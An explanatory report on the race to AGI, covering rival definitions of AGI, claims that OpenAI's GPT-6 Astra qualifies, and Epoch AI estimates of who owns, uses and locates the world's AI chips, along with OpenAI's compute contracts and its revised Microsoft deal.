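# Who is most likely to reach AGI first, and who controls the computing it depends on

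## What "first to AGI" and "control of infrastructure" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Several companies have said they intend to build one, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States, and Chinese laboratories are also trying to do so. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause in AI development because China would not pause, and said that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters", according to Curi, Mills and Fried's *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

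These systems run on AI chips, which are processors designed for the calculations AI needs, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Developers need the chips for training, which means making a model, and for inference, which means running it for users or for research. The computing power available for either is called "compute". Developers often rent chips in another company's data centre, so the company that reaches AGI first may not be the one that controls the machines. Large cloud companies' data centres also host systems for shops, banks and email, so control of this equipment gives a company power well beyond AI.

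### Definitions of AGI

The idea of AGI is older than the companies now competing to build it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes a 1997 definition from a discussion of international security that describes systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could be used in place of human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation.

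The best-known modern definition of AGI comes from the charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without ever having an original idea, as long as it did most paid work better than the people who do it now. The charter gives no way to measure this, which became awkward because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were for years due to end when AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the changes to this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under terms that the press uncovered in December 2024, AGI meant systems able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would decide whether AGI had been reached. In April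 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses a much stricter definition. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. The system would have to come up with a breakthrough mathematical conjecture rather than just prove one, or produce a theory of physics on the level of general relativity, or found a new genre of art. He also included the physical skill of athletes. When Kantrowitz objected that this sounded like superintelligence, Hassabis answered that individual humans had done these things. But no single human has done all of them, so his standard exceeds any one person's abilities. In January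 2026 he thought AGI was five to ten years away. By May he considered it possible within five years, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

Forecasters need something that a referee can check. Metaculus, a platform where people forecast future events, asks when the first general AI system will arrive, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies out its criteria. One unified system has to do four things:

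- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask it
- control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first answer

Nothing on this list calls for invention, and a single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the car.

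The winner can change with the definition. A company whose software took over most office work might satisfy OpenAI's charter without owning a robot. Under Metaculus's definition, the same company could lose to a weaker rival with better robotics, and it would not meet Hassabis's standard until its software could make discoveries like Einstein's. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recounts a 2023 argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford that implies the race ended years ago. They argued that language models were already general because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. This account separates generality from skill, so the first language models count as general even though they were clumsy, while a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman arithmetic.

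### Whether GPT-6 Astra already counts

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Before that, he had said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Earlier in the year he had put himself at "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

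Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang had declared AGI achieved once before, using a definition that R&D World describes as modest: an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He said 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia.

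A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, but these claims offer little to check. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined both statements and found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same complaint about Huang. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus, then argues that critics keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. That argument has some merit, since several of the objections to Astra would also disqualify most people.

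The firmest evidence comes from ARC Prize, a foundation whose tests measure how well AI systems learn new tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a player in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the other, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In that harness, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

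ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition the result was serious, but ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world, and the foundation believes a future AGI should also be able to solve them in the standard harness. Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the test covers only one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

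Astra does not meet Hassabis's definition, if only because it falls short on physical skill. It has not met the Metaculus criteria either. The launch demonstrations that Axios described were all software tasks, such as formatting a contract, drafting a tax return and laying out a circuit board, and Astra has not built the model car those criteria require. Whether it meets OpenAI's own definition is still disputed. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the idea of AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. That speed might be enough for an employer, but a handful of demonstrations is far from most economically valuable work, and Axios noted that Astra had yet to show it could do such tasks in the real world without critical errors.

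### Built, announced, deployed

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, three organisations could each claim to be first, one for building it, another for announcing it, and a third for releasing it to the public.

A laboratory can build a system without releasing it. Curi and colleagues report that five days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased and more powerful model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Outsiders learn of such models when the developer chooses to tell them, so they may not know for months who built AGI first. Being first in this sense could matter most, because a laboratory that uses a private AGI for AI research can extend its lead unseen.

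Announcements are much easier to date, and forecasting sites rely on them. Metaculus dates the arrival of general AI from the first public description of the system. Manifold's prediction market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* pays out on whoever has made the most progress if no organisation has revealed AGI by 2030. Announcements are also easy to make, and some of those who make them have something to gain. An opinion column in Mint points out that companies seeking capital benefit from persuading investors that the first to AGI will hold a permanent global monopoly, and that some governments benefit from declaring a race.

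Wide deployment is the most demanding of the three. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* counts a system only once customers outside the developer can use it, and only if it scores above 95% on a scale where GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. A developer needs a great deal of inference compute to serve the public, and safety concerns can delay a release even when it has enough. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add testing, offered it first to a limited set of organisations, and restricted its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A leader could easily lose this race to a less cautious follower. Deployment also lets rivals close part of the gap by training their own models on the public model's outputs, which is called distillation.

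### The layers of computing infrastructure

Control of infrastructure is the practical power to decide who may use chips, data centres or cloud services, for what purpose, and at what price. No single company has all of this power. A model such as Astra depends on several layers of suppliers, and the companies in each layer have a different kind of power over those in the others.

The makers of chipmaking tools are at the bottom. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits. A toolmaker, or the government that licenses its exports, can keep a country from making the most advanced chips.

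Chip design comes next. Nvidia leads, and Google and others design their own chips. When chips are scarce, a designer can choose which customers get them first.

Chip designers mostly outsource fabrication, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. These manufacturers can limit the world's supply of AI chips through how they allocate their capacity, and a stoppage at TSMC would hurt nearly every leading laboratory at once.

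Finished chips need data centres and electricity. Crusoe's campus at Abilene is part of this layer, as are the utilities that power such sites. A builder or a utility can delay when a developer's chips start working.

Cloud services rent out the working machines. The largest providers are hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data-centre fleets, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They can raise a customer's price, refuse it more capacity or close its account. Contracts limit this power, but they change. For example, Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner but OpenAI may now serve its customers from any cloud.

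A developer can also withdraw a model from the businesses that depend on it, or withhold some of its abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra's. It doesn't have this control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

The top layer consists of the products people use, such as search engines, phones, office software and social networks. Their owners decide which model hundreds of millions of people use by default, and collect the data those people produce.

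Control also takes effect faster at some layers than at others. A cloud provider could suspend a customer within hours, whereas a ban on chipmaking tools takes years to have its full effect, because it works by preventing new factories from opening. Governments can intervene in any layer from outside by law, for instance through export controls, which limit the chips and chipmaking tools that companies may sell abroad.

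### What a frontier model takes, and what to ask of each contender

A frontier laboratory is one whose models are among the most capable in the world. To stay there, it needs compute, research ideas, staff, data, money and, increasingly, research automation, which is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering. OpenAI says that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, in its largest training run yet, and that Astra was its first model for which other models did a significant part of the supervision during training. It also says that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

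People in the field disagree about which input most limits progress. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that there was some truth in the worry about data running out, but that developers could still get more from the data and designs they have. He suspects that AGI needs one or two further breakthroughs, perhaps in memory, long-term planning, or continual learning, which is the ability to go on learning after training ends. If he is right, a laboratory with better researchers could beat one with more chips, though it would still need chips to test its ideas. If larger versions of present methods are enough, the advantage goes to whoever can pay for and power the most hardware. Automating research probably also favours laboratories with more chips, because they could use them to do some of the work of extra staff.

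Five questions therefore apply to every company and government in contention:

- How good are its models? Tests that outsiders run count for more here than a developer's own tables.
- How much compute does it use, for training and for inference?
- How much compute does it own? A tenant and its landlord can use the same chips, but only one of them can evict the other.
- Who can cut it off? The answer may be a supplier, a cloud provider, an investor or a state.
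- What could stop it? It might run out of money or electricity, lose its best researchers, or have to halt training because a model proved unsafe. Regulators might step in, or its methods might simply stop improving.

Outsiders can test a released model themselves but can seldom count a company's chips, so the answers about compute rely far more on estimates and on what companies choose to disclose.

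## Who owns and who uses the world's AI chips

Most public estimates of who has how many AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies the inputs to AI development. Epoch infers the totals from financial reports, electricity figures and analysts' research, and keeps separate datasets for owners and users. Google owns the most chips by a wide margin. OpenAI, which owns very few, probably had a narrow lead among users at the end of 2025.

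### A common unit for different chips

The H100 is the Nvidia chip that led the surge in AI spending in 2023. Epoch converts every other chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision form of calculation that AI models can use:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing their speed at 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses their 16-bit speed.

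Converting chip counts to H100e can change the totals a good deal. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024 Nvidia sold about 139,000 H20s, a slower chip designed to comply with US export controls on China. Those chips amounted to only 21,000 H100e, so counting each H20 as one H100 would overstate their computing power almost sevenfold.

### How Epoch assigns chips to owners

Epoch estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from revenue and typical prices, and then divides them among buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group. For xAI, now the SpaceXAI laboratory inside Elon Musk's SpaceX, it bases its estimate on the capacity of the data centres in operation.

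Nvidia sells to many more customers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch estimates their individual shares. For example, analysts put Meta at about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data-centre products, and Epoch assumes that Meta bought only those, which puts Meta's share of data-centre revenue at about 11%.

Epoch then checked this share against Meta's capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. If the share had stayed at 11%, the portion of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, while Meta was spending more on AI. That seemed wrong, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. The big buyers' shares also have to fit Nvidia's disclosures. Nvidia said its top five customers accounted for a little over 50% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in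 January 2026.

Several of these inputs are rough, so Epoch uses a Monte Carlo model, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Epoch publishes the median result and a 90% interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that rents it out. It doesn't separate out investors who own part of a data centre through a joint venture, as they will at Meta's planned Hyperion site. Some owners have also pledged their chips as security for loans. The figures are therefore a better guide to who runs the chips today than to who would get them in a bankruptcy.

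### Five companies own most of the chips

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of these to Google's own TPUs, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other four companies bought most of their compute from Nvidia. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers.

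Even the largest owners also rent chips from other companies. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and resells it to its own customers. Epoch's ownership figures therefore don't include every chip that a hyperscaler controls.

Sales since then could move the 71% in either direction. Nvidia said that customers outside its top five led its growth in the January 2026 quarter, which would lower the hyperscalers' share if it continued. On the other hand, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more compute than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. Google may not own all of it, because Broadcom has planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.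 Once those sales begin, Epoch's rule of counting every TPU as Google's will no longer work, and Epoch has said it will revisit the rule.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch estimates how much computing power users have mostly from their electricity capacity and spending. OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory to have disclosed its power capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch combines these figures with the specifications of the Nvidia chips that OpenAI probably had each year, and estimates that its computing power grew from about 100,000 H100e to 1.7 million in two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) checks this estimate against press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which would buy a broadly similar amount at plausible rental prices.

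The computing power available to Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's frontier AI lab, is harder to measure. Epoch can estimate the total chip fleets of Google and Meta, but neither company publishes how much of its fleet goes to its lab.

The estimates below, for December 2025, come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover research, training and inference. The last column shows each median as a share of the five medians' total, 6.13 million H100e.

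| Laboratory | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

OpenAI's estimated lead over DeepMind is small and uncertain. The interval for DeepMind, 1 million to 2.5 million H100e, contains all of OpenAI's. If the two estimates are independent and roughly lognormal, the chance that OpenAI was ahead is about 60%.

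DeepMind's range is so wide because Google divides its machines among several uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems such as those that choose advertisements and videos. The estimate for OpenAI is uncertain for a different reason: its electrical power is known, but the number of chips has to be inferred from it. Better data about one company would therefore do little to narrow the estimate for the other.

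Epoch considers Anthropic almost certainly well behind OpenAI in 2025, even though their intervals also overlap. Some of the evidence compares the two companies directly. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, compared with 1.9 GW for OpenAI, and Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. The memo deserves some caution because it is a company's estimate of its competitor, but the cloud bills also suggest that Anthropic was behind.

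The OpenAI and Anthropic figures probably leave out inference that Microsoft and other cloud companies run on their own chips when they sell access to these laboratories' models. OpenAI earns some of the revenue but doesn't control the chips. Epoch's May analysis estimated that counting this inference would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, or 50% at most, and Anthropic's by roughly 25%. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind would then look more secure.

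Laboratories use only part of their compute to develop better models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference for its users and research and development, including training. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development. A laboratory with fewer customers could therefore have less total compute than OpenAI and still use as much to pursue AGI.

The median estimates of the five laboratories' use add up to 31% of the roughly 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. But chips take time to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100e were running and the laboratories used 38% of them. If it is six months, about 12 million were running and the laboratories used about half. The rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, open-weight models, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

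Parts of the table are already out of date. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's president had said the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. The gap between the two companies has probably narrowed, although spending is an imperfect measure of how many chips each has, because customers pay different prices. Some of Anthropic's new capacity comes from SpaceX, which agreed to rent it a data centre with about 300,000 H100e, half of SpaceXAI's total in the table.

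### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That growth has since slowed to about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months.

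If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent chips will make up most of it. Its growth is already close to that rate, at 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so the 3.3-fold average overstates the current pace. At 2.6-fold growth, the total would have grown from about 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 to about 31 million by mid-2026.

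It also implies that chips less than a year old made up about 60% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. A company can therefore rise quickly in the rankings by outbidding its rivals for a year or two, and it soon falls if it stops buying.

Growth may be slowing further, though Epoch AI found that the signs were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any sales of it when its quarter ended in July 2026.

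OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world total, which can't continue indefinitely. In a simple example from Epoch AI, the two together use 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total each year. They would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they could grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. To keep them growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, and global spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Well before the laboratories reached that limit, chip suppliers would have more influence over how fast each could expand.

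### Peak speed and useful work

Peak speed is a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve, because inference also depends on the amount and speed of the chip's memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index to account for these factors. It estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task step by step. In the test case, the model already has 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) in memory and processes about 1,000 more for each request.

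The results differ sharply from the H100e figures. The iXBT news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has eight times the inference capacity of an H200. In Epoch's sales data, an H200 counts as one H100e. Blackwell chips provided half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity for agents. Google's TPUv7 provided about 14%, and all other chips provided the remaining 13% or so. Total capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold.

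A fleet's age therefore matters as well as its size. In Epoch's model, Blackwell chips made up most of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025, so OpenAI could probably serve more agents than a rival with the same H100e total in older chips. Google's quarter of the world's compute can likewise serve fewer agents if much of it is early TPUs.

The index ignores how mature a chip's software is and how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch checked it against Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted speed. The jump to Blackwell was unusually large. Epoch expects Nvidia's next platform to improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, so capacity for agents should grow more slowly.

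### Where the chips are

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These figures are based on where chips are located, so a chip that Microsoft installed in Sweden would count as Swedish, while the ownership data would assign it to Microsoft. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records can show where the chips go next. Epoch adds an estimate of the chips China makes itself.

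The American share of the world's AI computing power is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report from Taipei, put it at 78% in the first half of 2026. An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, gave figures from Epoch's chart of 60% to 63% between 2022 and 2024 and about 72% in 2025. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, nearly twice its share of computing power, because it relies more on slower chips.

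China's 10% is higher than the 5% that Chinese companies own in Epoch's other dataset. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but smuggling may also explain much of the gap. The ownership data excludes chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. In a separate report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch estimated that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share of ownership from just over 5% to about 8%.

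Some smuggled chips can appear in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Even the highest smuggling estimate would leave China far behind the United States in AI chips.

Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, and neither dataset counts those as Chinese. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of the compute available to China in November 2026. The estimated share is a third for compute that could train the most advanced models, because the rented chips sit in much larger clusters than China's own. These estimates are sensitive to the method, and ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third of China's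 total compute before a new model lowered it.

Epoch's data on users doesn't yet include DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese laboratory, though Epoch counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers too. It started with the five American laboratories because it believes they had the most compute in 2025 and 2026, and because it knows the American industry better.

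## OpenAI: a leading developer that rents its computing

OpenAI rents almost all of its compute. According to Epoch AI, it rents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others. Google is also one of its main rivals. OpenAI's chance of reaching AGI first therefore depends on whether other companies keep building computing capacity for it and whether it can keep paying them.

### Its models in late 2026

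After GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first released cheaper models. Its list of releases shows GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price, on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for operating computers quickly and at scale, on 26 October. On 7 October, the company began offering GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide. It released a new flagship on 17 November. The announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work.

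Most of the evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra's strength comes from OpenAI. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. It also beat Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top general model, by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost, although Fable's score excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

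The 5% figure looks odd because TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the same prices for both models, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Nearly all of the difference would therefore have to come from Fable using far more tokens on the same tasks. That is possible, since OpenAI designed the new models to use fewer tokens, but it makes the result sensitive to how the testers set up each model.

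OpenAI looks weaker in coding. Mint describes Anthropic as clearly ahead on models and cites MirrorCode, a test of long programming tasks, where OpenAI's newest leading model still trailed one that Anthropic had offered in July. 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had made mistakes in its products and fallen behind its targets in pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model.

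OpenAI is therefore one of two or three laboratories that could plausibly claim to have the best public model, depending on the task. Its unreleased models may be further ahead, as the one behind the Millennium Prize proof was in September.

### An automated researcher by 2028, and Altman's AGI by December

OpenAI wants its models to take over its own research. In October 2025 it set targets of September 2026 for an automated "research intern" and March 2028 for a full AI researcher. Altman denied at the time that the company was hiding anything much better than its public models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Less than a year later, OpenAI had the model behind that proof. It declared the intern goal reached on 6 September 2026, Curi and colleagues report.

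OpenAI used its own measurements to judge the first goal. It defined an "intern" as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The goal for 2028 requires much more, because a researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running.

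Another sign of progress is that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI also assigned this rating itself, but it has less reason to exaggerate it than a benchmark score, because the rating brings more monitoring and stricter filters, which cost money and annoy customers.

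Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders in August for TIME magazine's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*. According to the summary in Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), Altman said that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI. Mark Chen, who leads its research, thought the company had come about 80% of the way. Altman cared most about whether a model could invent new things, and he expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model to do so in a way that mattered.

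钛媒体 points out that the system Altman promised is internal, so OpenAI could announce it without letting a customer, regulator or rival test it. Altman promised only that he would call it AGI, not that it would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. Chen's 80% isn't based on a public scale. The article suggests that a fair test at the end of the year would be whether OpenAI can show a system that clearly beats people on a broad set of paid tasks chosen by someone else. After Astra's launch, Altman reportedly dismissed the declaration of AGI as irrelevant marketing language.

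### How OpenAI gets its compute

Epoch AI estimates that the 1.9 GW OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would supply about 1.5 million American homes. About half of the compute running on that power went to research and training. Epoch also estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models. A shortage of chips therefore limits how many ideas OpenAI can try, as well as how large a model it can train.

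OpenAI still considers itself short of computing. Sachin Katti, who runs its compute work, said that the company should have bought more, according to 钛媒体. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is already roughly triple its 2025 budget.

OpenAI announced its main building programme, Stargate, in January 2025 with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. They planned to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres, and later set the capacity at 10 GW, about five times the total capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

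At Abilene, Stargate's first site, Crusoe builds the data halls, Oracle fills them with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle to use them. The builders borrow much of the money against the rent they expect to receive. By May 2025, Crusoe and its partners had raised about $15 billion for the 1.2 GW campus. By September, the campus was largely financed and partly running, with OpenAI doing early work there. Most of the rest of Stargate's $500 billion was still only planned.

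OpenAI's other large contracts also range from firm purchases to statements of intent:

- Microsoft: OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services. This is a commitment to spend, equal to five years of OpenAI's whole compute budget at the 2026 level, and Microsoft has to build or find much of the capacity.
- Oracle: the two companies agreed on 4.5 GW of Stargate capacity in July 2025. Press reports valued the contract at about $300 billion over five years, with most of the payments due from 2027. Oracle has to finance the chips before OpenAI pays for using them.
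- CoreWeave: three contracts signed in 2025 are worth up to $22.4 billion. CoreWeave borrows to buy the chips, and it already supplies OpenAI.
- Nvidia: a letter of intent from September 2025 spoke of 10 GW of Nvidia systems and up to $100 billion of investment, in stages. The $30 billion that Nvidia put in during February 2026 is less than a third of that sum.
- AMD: OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 GW of AMD's chips, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. In return it can earn AMD shares as it meets the targets.
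- Broadcom: the companies announced 10 GW of chips of OpenAI's own design, also in October 2025. The first is an inference chip called Jalapeño, which they plan to begin deploying at the end of 2026, according to 钛媒体.

These figures can't be added together, because some of the chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom would go into the same buildings that Oracle and Microsoft are supposed to provide. The three chip deals alone total 26 GW, almost 14 times what OpenAI had running at the end of 2025. Jalapeño could make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but OpenAI would still need someone else's data centre to put it in.

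### The Microsoft agreement

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider for years, and their old contract gave both companies a financial interest in how AGI was defined. If an expert panel had confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through Azure.

The companies dropped this arrangement on 27 April 2026. If OpenAI declared AGI now, no panel would have to verify the claim, because no payment or right in the contract depends on it. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however far the technology had advanced, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* explains. OpenAI would continue paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

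Each side gave something up. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can use other clouds but must launch its products on Azure first. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

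Under the new terms, OpenAI is also winding down the transfer of its frontier research to Microsoft, and will share only what Microsoft needs to sell the products. If OpenAI built AGI in 2027, Microsoft could probably sell it alongside OpenAI for several years, but might not learn how to build the next version. It is less clear what Microsoft could demand if OpenAI used the system only for its own research.

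Accounts of the deal differ on how long Microsoft's licence lasts and how the cap works. The Irish Times writes that Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence after 2032, but The Decoder and 钛媒体 both report that the licence runs until 2032, which is more likely to be right. The Irish Times' source expected an annual cap, while 钛媒体 cites a reported total cap of $38 billion that neither company has confirmed. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach that total after earning $190 billion.

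In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership again. But the main concession it describes, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access, was part of the April deal, so the article may be a late account of that deal.

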